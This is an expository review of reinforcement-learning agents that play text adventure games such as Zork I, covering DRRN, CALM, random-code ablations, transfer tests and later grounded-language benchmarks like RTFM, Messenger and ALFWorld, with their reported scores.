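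| DRRN | The valid-action list | 1.6 million turns | 10.7% | 32.6 |

(The conference version by Hausknecht and colleagues prints DRRN's average as 1.7 per cent, but the scores it lists for each game come to 10.7.)

The best agent got about a tenth of the available points on average. In five of the games, including *Anchorhead*, none of the four players scored any points. Even these low averages somewhat overstate the agents' skill. In *Adventure*, all four players finished with 36 points out of 350, which every player gets at the start. In *Detective*, one of the easiest games, the random player got 114 points out of 360 mostly by walking around, and DRRN got 198.

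DRRN, the agent that lit the lantern in the Zork I log, later found an art gallery and took a painting, which earned 4 points. On the next turn, its highest-valued command was "put down paintings", at 7.71, just ahead of "north" at 7.42. It dropped the painting and left without it. Zork I is a game about collecting treasures, and a person who had read the description of a painting "of unparalleled beauty" would probably have kept it. DRRN had learned that taking the painting earned points, but apparently had not learned that the painting was worth keeping.

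Later agents did somewhat better. The highest average in the results that Osborne and colleagues collected in 2022 was 22.3 per cent, but it covered only 15 games. An agent that treated each turn as a reading-comprehension problem averaged 17 per cent over 33 games and had or tied the best score in 23 of them. These averages are not comparable because they cover different sets of games, as is often the case in this literature.

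### CALM: coming up with the commands

DRRN outscored TDQN by a wide margin, and the main difference between them was that DRRN chose commands from a list while TDQN had to compose its own. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) tried to do without the list. Their Contextual Action Language Model (CALM) proposes commands that a human player might type.

CALM started as GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large collection of web pages, whereas the other agents started from scratch. Yao and colleagues trained it further on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that plays text games together. The transcripts covered 590 games and contained about 220,000 examples, from which CALM learned to predict a player's command given the current observation, the previous observation and the previous command. The researchers left out transcripts of the 28 Jericho games on which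 they would test it.

CALM proposed 30 commands on each turn. A small classifier screened out those the game seemed to reject, and a DRRN learned Q-values for the rest by trial and error. CALM did not change during play, so only the DRRN adapted to the particular game.

This combination averaged 9.4 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for NAIL, the best earlier agent that did not use the list. DRRN with the list averaged 13.0 per cent on the same 28 games. On eight of them, CALM beat both DRRN and another agent that relied on the list in training. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM helped by leaving out valid but pointless commands that people never type, such as "throw egg at sword".

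They also ran versions of the agent with parts missing, which help show where the gain came from. A version trained only on the transcripts, without the web pages, averaged 6.8 per cent. Ordinary GPT-2, without the transcripts, could not produce commands that the games would accept. A much simpler model, which counted word pairs in human commands and combined common verbs with nouns on the screen, averaged 5.5 per cent. When the agent picked at random from CALM's proposals, with no DRRN to learn their values, it averaged 1.8 per cent.

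The drop from 9.4 to 6.8 is the best evidence among these scores that knowing a language helps an agent act. Both versions used the same transcripts and method of play but differed in how much English text they had been trained on beforehand. However, the lower figure comes from a single run per game, and GPT-2 may also have learned facts about games, as well as word meanings, from the web.

Proposing commands takes more knowledge of language than choosing them from a list, because the agent has to know what can be done with an object before it can try it. Yao and colleagues printed CALM's proposals for a few turns of Zork I. In the dark cellar, where the player needs to light the lantern, the 30 proposals included "sing", "sleep" and "turn off lamp", but not "turn on lantern", which was on the valid-action list for that turn. An agent with the list only has to learn by trial that this command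 works better than the others, while an agent without it has to connect darkness with lanterns, or at least have seen other players light one in the dark.

Even a model that generates commands may not understand them, because it can propose "open door" just because people often type it. When CALM was limited to ten proposals, most were common commands like "east", and its average score fell to 5.6 per cent, about the same as the word-pair model's. Its advantage over that model came from the less common, more specific commands further down its list.

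### One number for several abilities

All these agents except NAIL and the random player practised on the same games they were scored on. DRRN's score on a Jericho game was its average over the last 100 playthroughs of training. By then it had seen the opening scenes thousands of times, and an agent that only remembered which command had worked after which text could have scored just as well. Hausknecht and colleagues acknowledged that training and testing on individual games was enough only for a proof of concept. Further tests justified the concern about memorisation. In 2021, Yao and colleagues found that DRRN scored about as well when random codes replaced all the text, and other researchers found that it did poorly on games it had not practised.

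Scores also depend on how an agent explores. In *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022) designed an agent called XTX that starts each playthrough by imitating its best earlier ones, then looks for something new once it reaches the edge of the territory it knows. XTX scored 103 in Zork I, compared with 44 for the best earlier method they tested. With the game's random events left in, the scores were 67 and 41. They changed some other parts of the agent too, but the main difference was in how it explored, so the higher score doesn't mean that XTX understood English more than twice as well. Similarly, in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020), a new exploration strategy raised one agent's best score in Detective from 274 to 330.

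An agent can also find good moves and fail to repeat them. If CALM's agent had consistently matched its best playthrough of each game, it would have averaged 14.7 per cent instead of 9.4. It had already typed the commands needed for the higher score, so the shortfall did not come from failing to propose them. Memory within a game is another limit. Côté and colleagues point out that LSTM-DQN and the original DRRN based each choice on the current observation alone, so neither could remember what it had read in earlier rooms. Narasimhan and colleagues left out a second quest in Fantasy World, finding a hidden tomb, because it required the player to memorise events and plan ahead.

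A low score is not good evidence that an agent fails to understand. The game *9:05*, for example, awards its only point at the end, so an agent that understood every sentence but made one wrong turn would score zero, the same as an agent that understood nothing.

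## Experiments that remove the meaning of the words

An agent's score alone does not show how much it relied on reading. One way to find out is to remove the meaning of the words, leave the rest of the game unchanged, and see how far the score falls. In 2021, Yao and colleagues tested DRRN this way by replacing every observation and command with a random code, a change they thought would probably make the games unplayable for people. DRRN scored about as well as before.

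### Four versions of one agent

Yao and colleagues used 12 Jericho games, leaving out those in which DRRN could not score at all. All the agents chose from the valid-action list and differed only in how the text was processed. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on eight copies of a game at once, and every result is an average of three runs. Random events came out the same way in every playthrough.

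**Normal text.** Small networks read the observation and the commands, and training adjusted those networks along with the rest of the agent.

The location-only experiment replaced each observation with the name of the room. In the living room of Zork I, the agent saw "Living Room" and nothing about the rug, the trap door or its own inventory. The commands stayed in English.

**Hash encoding.** A hash function turns a text into a whole number, always the same number for the same text. In an illustration by Yao and colleagues, the living-room paragraph becomes 0x6fc (a number in base 16) and "move rug" becomes 0x3a04. The number then sets the starting point of a random-number generator, which produces a vector of random values. If h is the hash function and G the generator, then

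Q(o, a) = g(G(h(o)), G(h(a)))

The codes stay fixed during training, and only g, the network that turns the two vectors into a value, is trained. Identical texts get identical vectors, but two texts that differ by one word get vectors no more similar than those of two random texts.

**Inverse dynamics decoding.** This version kept the normal text and gave the agent the extra task of working out which command came between two successive observations. In an example from a Microsoft Research blog post, the player stands at the foot of a tall tree and then sits on a large branch with feet dangling, so the command was probably "climb tree".

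The penalty for a bad guess is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the command the agent had used. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. To keep it low, the network has to preserve whatever in the text shows what a command did, even if no points depend on it. The agent also had to reconstruct each command from the command's own vector. It received the guessing penalty as a bonus reward, which encouraged it to explore where it could not yet explain the results of its commands. This condition changed how the agent explored as well as how it represented text.

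### Learning Zork from random codes

In the worked example of Q-learning on Zork I, the estimate for "move rug" reached about 2.5 on the third playthrough that ended in the cellar. An agent that sees only codes makes the same calculation. On screen 0x6fc it tries 0x3a04 ("move rug"), gets no points, and arrives at screen 0x103b, where it already has a high estimate for 0x16bb ("open trap"). So it raises its estimate for 0x3a04. With more practice it reliably reaches the cellar and collects the 25 points, without any information about rugs.

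Suppose the player reaches the living room still carrying the leaflet from the mailbox. The text on the screen differs by a word or two, and moving the rug is as useful as before. The table below shows the new estimate for a toy version of each agent. Each vector has two invented numbers, and the value network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

| | Familiar screen | Weights after training | Estimate for "move rug" | Screen with the leaflet | New estimate |
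|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading network | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | (1.9, 1.1) | 1.9 + 0.55 = 2.45 |
| Random codes | (0.6, −0.8) | (1.5, −2) | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

The reading network gives the two screens similar vectors because they share most of their words, so nearly all of the old estimate carries over. The two random codes are at right angles, so none of it carries over. Long random vectors are almost always close to right angles, so with longer codes the agent's new estimate would be a small random number.

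The agent with codes then has to learn the move again for a player with a leaflet. This matters little if it sees that screen hundreds of times in training, but a lot if the screen first appears during the test. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Zork I and then had software reword the text, either by paraphrasing it or swapping in synonyms. The agent with random codes inevitably failed to score in either version, because the new texts had new codes. More informatively, an agent that read through RoBERTa, a pretrained language model whose settings stayed fixed during the game, scored about as much as it had with the original wording.

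### Parity, not a win for nonsense

The next table gives the results from 2021. In each cell, the first number is the agent's average score over the last 100 playthroughs of training, and the second is its highest score in any playthrough. Both are averages over the three runs.

| Game | Points available | Normal text | Location only | Random codes | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 51 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
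| Deephome | 300 | 57 / 66 | 8.5 / 27 | 58 / 67 | 57.6 / 67 |
| Detective | 360 | 290 / 337 | 86.3 / 350 | 290 / 317 | 290 / 323 |
| Dragon | 25 | −5.0 / 6 | −5.4 / 3 | −5.0 / 7 | −2.7 / 8 |
| Enchanter | 400 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 30 | 20 / 30 |
| Inhumane | 90 | 21.1 / 45 | 12.4 / 40 | 21.9 / 45 | 19.6 / 45 |
| Library | 30 | 15.7 / 21 | 12.8 / 21 | 17 / 21 | 16.2 / 21 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 12.7 / 23 | 11.6 / 21 | 14.8 / 23 | 13.5 / 23 |
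| Omniquest | 50 | 4.9 / 5 | 4.9 / 5 | 4.9 / 5 | 5.3 / 10 |
| Pentari | 70 | 26.5 / 45 | 21.7 / 45 | 51.9 / 60 | 37.2 / 50 |
| Zork I | 350 | 39.4 / 53 | 29 / 46 | 35.5 / 50 | 43.1 / 87 |
| Zork III | 7 | 0.4 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 4 | 0.4 / 4 | 0.4 / 4 |
| Average, normalised | 1 | .21 / .38 | .12 / .35 | .25 / .39 | .23 / .40 |

The agent's average final score was highest with random codes, at .25, compared with .21 for normal text. It scored higher with the codes than with normal text in five games, the same in six, and lower only in Zork I. The agent seems to play better when it can't read, though that conclusion may be premature.

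But most of the lead comes from Pentari, where the score almost doubled. Without that game, normal text averages .196 and random codes average .201, which is a tie. Inverse dynamics averages .206. Yao and colleagues did not report how much the three runs differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the Pentari result was luck.

Pentari also suits an agent that memorises. Hausknecht and colleagues list a solution of only 34 commands, with points about every five steps, and note that some of the commands are not words in an English dictionary. Agents that read can also score around 50. KG-A2C, which builds a graph of facts from the game's text, scored 50.7 on Pentari in the results that Yao and colleagues printed in their work on CALM. The gap may therefore be due as much to the baseline's low score of 26.5 as to the high score of 51.9 for codes.

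Fixed random events could have favoured memory, since a memorised sequence of commands always works. So Yao and colleagues also ran each game with random events that changed from one playthrough to the next. The agents with normal text, random codes and inverse dynamics all averaged around 17 per cent. Most of the drop came from Dragon, Zork I and Zork III. The variations included occasional rewording of the text, and each rewording produces a new code. The agent with codes still did as well as the others, presumably because it had met the common variants often enough to learn each of them. There was only one run per game, but the result also suggests that the three agents perform about equally well.

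The location-only agent could still read its commands and the names of rooms, so it had more English to work with than the agent with codes, but its average score was only half as high. It found good moves almost as often as the agent with normal text, with highest scores that averaged .35 against .38. In Detective it once reached 350 of 360 points, the highest of any agent, but it averaged only 86. About half of its overall deficit comes from that game.

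The location-only agent had difficulty because it received the same input in different situations. In Zork I, a player above the open trap door should go down only if carrying the lantern. The agent received "Living Room" with or without the lantern, so it had to give "down" a single value. Random codes differ between the two cases. In this experiment, telling situations apart mattered more for the scores than reading their descriptions.

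### Why the codes did no worse

Yao and colleagues suggest that the codes may help because they stay fixed. A reading network changes throughout training, so the vector it produces for a given paragraph changes too, and the value network has to keep adjusting. Gruppi and colleagues found support for this using two pretrained language models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, as the reader. Agents learned better when the language model was frozen than when it was adjusted using the game's rewards, both in Zork I and in a set of household games.

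Gruppi and colleagues also looked at how the adjustment changed RoBERTa's word vectors. After training on Zork I, the vector for "bloody axe" had moved towards "kitchen", because both appear in an early sequence that earns points. "Egg" and "nest" had moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. The agent was replacing general knowledge about the words with facts about one game's scoring, which they call semantic degeneration.

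This complicates the 2021 experiment, which changed two things at once. The random codes had no useful relation to one another, but they were also stable, so some harm from the first change could have cancelled out some benefit from the second. Gruppi and colleagues later ran a cleaner test, comparing random codes with a reader that was already trained on English and stayed fixed.

Similar wording can also mislead an agent. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses the trap door again as an example. Adding the word "lantern" to the inventory barely changes the text, but it determines whether the player can explore the cellar or dies there. A network that gives similar texts similar values has to learn to treat that word as an exception. An agent that receives codes instead of text doesn't, because similar texts don't get similar codes.

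A more basic reason not to read too much into the tie is that the network in the normal-text condition started without any English, and the experiment included no agent that knew what the words meant. If every English word in Zork I had been consistently replaced with its own invented word, the network would have had just as much information, because it could still have detected that two paragraphs shared most of their words. The normal-text condition offered the agent these patterns of shared wording, and hash encoding removed them. Shared wording therefore made no measurable difference to DRRN's scores in games it had practised.

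### From Zork I to Zork III

Even if two agents score equally, the one that read normal text might have learned something about words that its own game did not reward. To check, Yao and colleagues froze the reading networks trained on Zork I and trained a new value network on Zork III for 10,000 steps. They chose these two games as the most similar pair in Jericho.

| Reader brought from Zork I | Score in Zork III, out of 7 |
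|---|---|
| Normal text | Below the score for random codes |
| Random codes | About 0.3 |
| Inverse dynamics | About 1 |
| None (trained on Zork III from scratch for 100,000 steps) | About 0.4 at best |

Random codes contain nothing learned, so the agent that used them was in effect starting afresh. The ordinary reading network did worse, because whatever it had learned about text in Zork I hindered it in the sequel.

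A plot of the agents' internal vectors suggests why. Yao and colleagues followed a complete solution of Zork I and compared situations from the first 30 steps, which the agents knew well, with those from the last 170, which they had never reached. The ordinary network put the unfamiliar situations in a separate region, even when they took place in a familiar room. It had apparently learned to represent text by its estimated reward, and it had no estimates for situations it had not reached. The inverse-dynamics network placed living-room situations near one another whether it had seen them or not.

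The score of about 1 in Zork III is the best sign in the paper that a small network can learn something from one game's text that is useful in another. But the gain is less than one point, and the two games come from the same company and series. The inverse-dynamics agent may also have transferred better because it had read more of Zork I. Its best scores in that game were 54, 94 and 113 in the three runs, while no run of any other version scored above 55. Microsoft Research reports that the agent found its way through a maze of identical passages, collected some coins, and reached a treasure room beyond a cyclops. The agent also received a bonus for exploring, so its better representation of text can't fully explain these results.

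### Where codes stop working

In 2022, Gu and colleagues, including Yao, tried using text and codes together. They picked six games in which agents with more elaborate language processing had done well, because they thought such games probably depend on information that is not on the current screen, such as where the player last saw the lantern.

They gave DRRN a two-part record of places. The first part identified the current room by its own name and the names of the rooms next to it, which helps in a maze where every room has the same name. Jericho's save and restore functions let the software step into each neighbouring room and come back. The second part held the latest description of every room the player had visited. The software turned each part into a random code and added it to the reading networks' output, so the agent could read the text on the current screen but had only codes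 for everything else.

For comparison, they replaced the record with a code for the true state of the game, taken from Jericho. Then they removed all the reading networks, leaving the agent with only the codes. The table gives average final scores, with the first three rows repeated from 2021.

| Agent | Zork I | Zork III | Pentari | Detective | Ludicorp | Inhumane | Average, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
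| Normal text | 39.4 | 0.4 | 26.5 | 290 | 12.7 | 21.1 | .28 |
| Random codes (2021) | 35.5 | 0.4 | 51.9 | 290 | 14.8 | 21.9 | .34 |
| Inverse dynamics | 43.1 | 0.4 | 37.2 | 290 | 13.5 | 19.6 | .30 |
| Text and record of places | 51.2 | 1.33 | 44.4 | 288.8 | 16.7 | 25.7 | .36 |
| Text and true state | 53.6 | 1.50 | 46.1 | 289.9 | 15.9 | 24.1 | .37 |
| Record of places, no text | 4.13 | 0.85 | 20.3 | 281.3 | 10.15 | 1.9 | .21 |
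| True state, no text | 6.25 | 1.02 | 20 | 280 | 9.5 | 1.1 | .22 |

The agent with the record averaged .36, up from .28, but it also had inverse dynamics decoding and an attention mechanism that matches words in a command to words in the observation. Knowing the true state gave an average only slightly higher, .37, so a label was nearly all this agent needed to make up for information missing from the screen. An agent that instead retrieved and read earlier passages of the game averaged .41, largely because it scored 3 in Zork III. KG-A2C averaged .27.

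Without the reading networks, the average fell to .21, and to .22 with the true state. Detective's score hardly changed, so these averages understate the drop in the other five games. Across those five, the average with the record of places fell from .27 with text to .10 without text. In Zork I, the score dropped from 51.2 to 4.13, and an agent that always knew the game's exact state, but saw each state as an unrelated label, could barely get into the house.

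The codes in this experiment were made differently from those in 2021, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding that an agent given only codes did as well as one that read the text. The 2021 agent had separate codes for the game's latest message, the inventory and the room description. Gu and colleagues point out that two situations with the same inventory therefore still shared part of their representation.

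A published playthrough of Zork I contains a good example. The agent has the sword and the lantern and has just opened the trap door. Before going down, it opens the trophy case, which brings no benefit.

| | After "open trap" | After "open case" |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The door opens on a staircase | "Opened." |
| Inventory | Lantern and sword | The same |
| Room description | A rug beside an open trap door | The same |
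| True state | Trophy case closed | Trophy case open |

With separate codes, opening the case changes only the code for the message. The other two match what the agent has seen before, so much of what it has learned about going down with a lantern still applies. With a single code for the true state, opening the case changes the whole code, and the agent has to learn the value of "down" again. This happens with every detail, important or not. Ten doors, windows and containers that can each be open or shut produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, each with its own unrelated code. An agent with 100,000 steps of practice cannot learn the right move separately in every one.

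The commands also had separate codes. In the 2021 experiment, "take all" had the same code in every room, so the agent could learn that it is often a good command. The codes removed all resemblance between different texts, but the agent could still recognize a text it had seen before.

The two papers are consistent on this reading. Labels are enough for an agent to recognise a situation it has met before and repeat what worked. When the game produces more situations than the agent can practise, the agent needs a way to treat new situations like old ones. Text provides one because similar situations tend to have descriptions that share words. Gu and colleagues describe this as the importance of semantics. For networks that learned every word from one game, shared wording explains the result just as well, and using shared wording requires much less than knowing what the words mean.

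### What the valid-action list leaves to test

An agent that sees only codes cannot compose a command such as "move rug", because the codes give it no way to arrive at the words. It has to choose from a set of commands it is given. The 2021 experiment was therefore possible only because Jericho had already produced the commands, which is the part of the task that most obviously needs language.

The list can give away the answer to a puzzle. In the playthrough printed by Gu and colleagues, the agent meets a cyclops who blocks a staircase, and it enters the command "odysse", which is apparently how the game stores "Odysseus". The cyclops hears the name of his father's enemy and runs away through a wall, and the agent climbs the stairs for 25 points. A person would need to know some Greek myth or find a hint to think of saying "Odysseus", but the agent only needed to try an item on the list.

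Training and testing on the same game also favours memory. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend that agents produce their own commands and be tested on different games from those they were trained on.

Taking away the list is not enough if the agent trains on the same game it is tested on. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (Ryu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small agent that composes commands by filling in templates. The agent used the list only in training, when it took a random command from the list on three turns out of ten and was also trained to favour the templates and objects that appeared there. Without the list at test time, it averaged 33 per cent over ten games and scored 46.3 points in Zork I.

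When Ryu and colleagues stopped the random draws from the list, the agent scored zero in Zork I. Strengthening the other signal, which also came from the list, raised the score to 18.3. So the agent, which began with no knowledge of English, could eventually type acceptable commands without the list because it had already learned from the list which commands work in that game.

The list affects pretrained language models as well. *TALES* reports results for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on cooking games made with TextWorld. With a minimal prompt, it scored 18 per cent. The score rose to 39 per cent when the prompt included the available commands on each turn, and to 32 per cent when it included only the command templates, which a player can see by typing "help". Scores from studies with different prompts are therefore hard to compare, even when the game and the model are the same.

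### Readers that already know some English

DRRN is tiny by current standards. Ryu and colleagues count about 1.5 million parameters in its version for Zork I, while the GPT-2 model inside CALM had 117 million. The findings from 2021 and 2022 are about small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show what happens when an agent already has knowledge of the language. CALM scored lower without its pretraining on web pages, which suggests that such knowledge can help.

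Gruppi and colleagues tested this more directly, because their agents differed only in the part that read the text. In their games, the player tidies a house by choosing from a list of commands, for example to put a dirty whisk in the dishwasher, so it helps to know where things belong. The table gives normalised scores for games of medium difficulty, first with words from training and then with words that had not appeared in training.

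| Reader | Familiar words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | .58 | .15 |
| Pretrained word vectors (GloVe) | .58 | .43 |
| ALBERT, frozen | .66 | .65 |
| RoBERTa, frozen | .70 | .53 |

The codes scored the same as the simpler of the pretrained readers on familiar words, and not far below the language models. Their score fell by about three-quarters on new words, while ALBERT's barely fell.

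Results at other levels of difficulty are less regular, and the tie does not always hold. In the easiest games, random codes scored only .31 even with familiar words, against .94 for RoBERTa. It is unclear why the codes did worse in easy games than in medium ones. In the hardest games, where the player has six or seven objects to put away, all scores with new words were low: .09 for the codes, .16 for ALBERT, .19 for RoBERTa, and .26 for the older GloVe vectors.

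## Tests in worlds the agent has not seen

An agent can rely less on memory in a world it has not seen, so if knowing what words mean helps it act, the benefit should be clearest there. A world can be unfamiliar in several ways. A new kitchen may hold the same food in different places, a monster may have a new weakness, a manual may call a mage a wizard, or the world may appear as pictures instead of text. Moving from Zork I to Zork III changed the map, the puzzles and the wording together, and the best reader gained less than a point there. Other experiments have come closer to changing one thing at a time.

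### New kitchens, familiar words

The mildest change from the training worlds is a new layout. Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used TextWorld to generate more than 500 cooking games, each with its own map and recipe, for *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*. The player finds the recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares them as directed, earning a point for each correct step. A mistake, such as slicing a carrot that should be diced, ends the game. The easiest games have one ingredient and one room, and the hardest have up to three ingredients and six rooms. At each difficulty level, agents trained on either 20 or 100 games and then played 20 new ones. They always chose from a list of commands.

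An agent playing a cooking game has to remember where things are and what has already happened to them. Adhikari and colleagues built an agent called GATA that keeps this information in a *belief graph*. The graph has a number between −1 and 1 for every pair of 99 things in the game's vocabulary and each of 10 relations. The number represents how strongly the agent believes that the relation holds, for example that the carrot is in the fridge. A network updates these 98,010 numbers after each command.

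The network learned to do this before GATA played for points. It trained on recordings of other cooking games, learning to store enough in the graph for a second network to reconstruct the latest observation or, in another version, to distinguish that observation from a random one. The rest of the agent then learned Q-values by trial and error. The table gives normalised percentage scores on new games after training on 100 games. The GATA row is for the version trained to distinguish observations.

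| What the agent used | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 62.5 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 17.7 | 34.6 |
| Text and GATA's belief graph | 62.5 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| The true state, as a graph | 95.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 52.8 |

Adhikari and colleagues report that GATA beat the text-only agent by 24.2 per cent on average. This is the mean of ten relative gains, one for each combination of table column and training-set size. In one of the ten, the score rose from 16.7 to 41.7, a gain of 150 per cent, while the other nine gains average about 10 per cent.

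The bottom row is more informative. At levels 1 and 2 the whole game takes place in one room, so there is little to forget or overlook, yet at level 2 the agents scored 95 with the true state and about 32 with text. They could evidently learn how to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but they were failing to work out its state from sentences about it.

Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that an agent understood the words, because only the arrangement was new. GATA had a list of all the things and relations from the start, and the rules were the same in every kitchen. An agent could follow the recipes just by matching their words to its list of commands.

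### New rules, and a manual that states them

A knife dices carrots in every cooking game, so an agent can learn that once and stop reading about it. In *RTFM* ("Read to Fight Monsters"), Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) changed the rules from one game to the next and put them in a manual, so the agent couldn't rely on rules it had learned in earlier games. *RTFM* closely resembles a text game. The agent moves around a grid instead of typing commands, but it perceives only words, including the contents of each square.

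In one game, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. According to the manual, goblins belong to that team, and fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and a weapon that works only against the bat. To win, the agent must use the manual to work out that the goblin is its target and that the sword will defeat it, then pick up the sword and attack. It loses if it fights the bat or attacks the goblin with the wrong weapon.

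Zhong and colleagues made sure that no assignment of monsters, teams, weapon types and elements appeared in both training and test games. There were also more than two million possible sets of rules, too many to memorise.

Their agent, txt2π, uses the manual to adjust how it processes the grid. For each feature that its network detects in a square, it computes two numbers from the text, γ and β, and replaces the feature with

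(1 + γ) × feature + β

setting any negative result to zero. Suppose a feature with a value of 0.5 responds to fanatical weapons. If the manual recommends them, γ might be 3 and β 0, which raises the feature to 2. If they are useless in this game, a γ of −1 removes it. txt2π also does the reverse and uses the grid to adjust how it processes the manual. An earlier method, FiLM, works only from text to grid.

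In the simplest version of the game, where monsters stand still and each team has only one, txt2π won 83 per cent of games with new rules, FiLM won 49 per cent and an ordinary image-processing network won 25 per cent. With two monsters and two weapons, an agent that guesses both should win a quarter of the time, about as often as the ordinary network. One that identifies the monster but guesses the weapon should win half, about as often as FiLM. Zhong and colleagues saw weaker versions of their agent pick up a random weapon and attack the right monster.

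The full game has moving monsters, several monsters to a team and more varied sentences. People can solve it consistently, but txt2π could learn it only by working up through easier versions. Under new rules, it won 55 per cent of games on a small grid and 43 per cent on a larger grid after training at that size. These averages are close to the score for guessing the weapon, but results varied widely among the five training runs. Zhong and colleagues describe some agents that won about 80 per cent of games and consistently fetched the right weapon, and others that won about 50 per cent and sometimes fetched the wrong one.

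The successful agents had learned to act on sentences they had never read. An agent that gets a random code in place of each whole observation can't do this, because it can only recognise texts it has seen before. But the successful agents didn't need to know what "fanatical" means, since fanatical weapons beat fire in one game and poison in another. In a smaller experiment, Zhong and colleagues used single letters as names, with rules such as "a beats b", and agents still coped with combinations they had not met in training. The names could be anything, but the agents had to learn how to act on "beats" and other wordings of the same relation.

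### New words for things on the screen

In RTFM, the manual and the grid use the same word for a goblin, so the agent can match them by spelling. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removes this shortcut with a game called Messenger, whose grid shows only symbols. The agent has to collect a message from one character or object, deliver it to another and avoid an enemy. The manual describes the role of each character or object but not which symbol represents it, and it may use different names for the same character, such as "mage" and "wizard".

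Hanjie and colleagues paid online workers to write 5,316 descriptions. In one, "the top-secret paperwork is in the crook's possession" means that the thief has the message. The test games used new descriptions and gave characters new roles, so if the mage was the goal in a test game, it had never been the goal in training.

Their agent, EMMA, learns which descriptions go with which symbol by a method called attention. It computes a score for each description in relation to the symbol and converts the scores into weights:

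weight of description *j* = e^(score of *j*) / sum of e^(score) over all descriptions

Before training, the scores are roughly equal, so with three descriptions each has a weight of about one third. Suppose that after training the mage's symbol scores 3 with the description of the mage and 0 with the other two. Since e³ is about 20.1, the mage's description gets a weight of 20.1/22.1, or about 0.91, and the other two get about 0.045 each. EMMA then represents the symbol almost entirely by the information in that description, such as that the mage is the goal. The part of the agent that controls movement therefore has to learn how to approach goals and avoid enemies, but needn't learn anything about mages.

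The test has three stages. In the first, the characters and objects stand still. In the second, they may chase the player or flee. In the third, there may be two mages, and the player can tell which one the manual describes only by how they move. The table gives the percentage of test games won.

| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π, adapted from RTFM | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
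| Matching by word counts | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| An agent told which description fits which symbol | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| People | 98 | 98 | 84 |

The top row shows that high scores in training may not carry over to new games. txt2π won 98 per cent of its training games in stage 1 and 94 per cent in stage 2, but did worse on new games than an agent moving at random. It had presumably learned each symbol's usual role, so if a mage had never been the goal in training, it would run away from the mage even when a new game made it the goal.

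Counting how often words and symbols appear together could partly show which words refer to which symbols. Hanjie and colleagues prevented this for half of the characters and objects. The mage, the orb and the sword, for example, always appeared together in training, so counting could not show which of them "wizard" referred to. At stage 2, the counting method won 22 per cent of these training games and EMMA won 95 per cent. EMMA had to learn what the words referred to from the points it got for running into things.

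EMMA also won 75 per cent of stage-2 games whose manuals used synonyms absent from training. This is better evidence that meaning carried over than any result from the cooking games or RTFM, but EMMA's knowledge of synonyms came from BERT, the pretrained language model it used to read the manual, rather than from playing. BERT's weights stayed fixed during training. It already represented "mage" and "wizard" as similar, and EMMA learned by playing how to connect such words to a symbol in the game.

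Words for movement caused the low score at stage 3. An agent told which description fitted which symbol won 80 per cent of games, so the rest of the task was manageable. EMMA could match a noun to a symbol from a single frame, but it had to compare positions over several turns to match "fleeing" to the right mage.

### From sentences to pictures

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combines TextWorld with ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in a simulated 3D home, so that an agent can learn a task in words and then carry it out in a world of images. A typical task is to clean a cloth and put it in the bathtub.

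The two worlds match because both come from the same list of facts. If a mug is in a closed microwave, TextWorld describes the closed microwave in a sentence and the 3D simulator draws it. The commands match less closely, because "Go to microwave 1" is a single command in the text world but a series of small steps and turns in the 3D one.

Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, in text. They first tried reinforcement learning, but BUTLER has to write its own commands, and they estimated the chance of producing a valid ten-word command at random at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. They instead trained it to imitate a rule-based expert, which supplied the correct move in situations that BUTLER's own actions had led to. In the 3D home, an object detector turned each image into a sentence like those BUTLER was trained on, such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1", and a route planner with a ready-made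 map turned BUTLER's commands into movements.

The table shows how much BUTLER's performance dropped, measured by the percentage of tasks completed, for a single agent that learned all six types of task.

| Test | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text world | 40 | 35 |
| 3D home, with perfect recognition and movement | 37 | 26 |
| 3D home, with the real detector and route planner | 19 | 10 |
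| The same, with goals in people's own words | 8 | 3 |

In new rooms, the agent lost about a quarter of its successes even with perfect recognition. One reason is that the text world does not model size, so a large pot always fits in a microwave. Mistakes in recognition and movement had a larger effect, lowering the success rate from 26 to 10 per cent. Shridhar and colleagues picked the best of eight training runs for each test, so a typical agent would have done worse.

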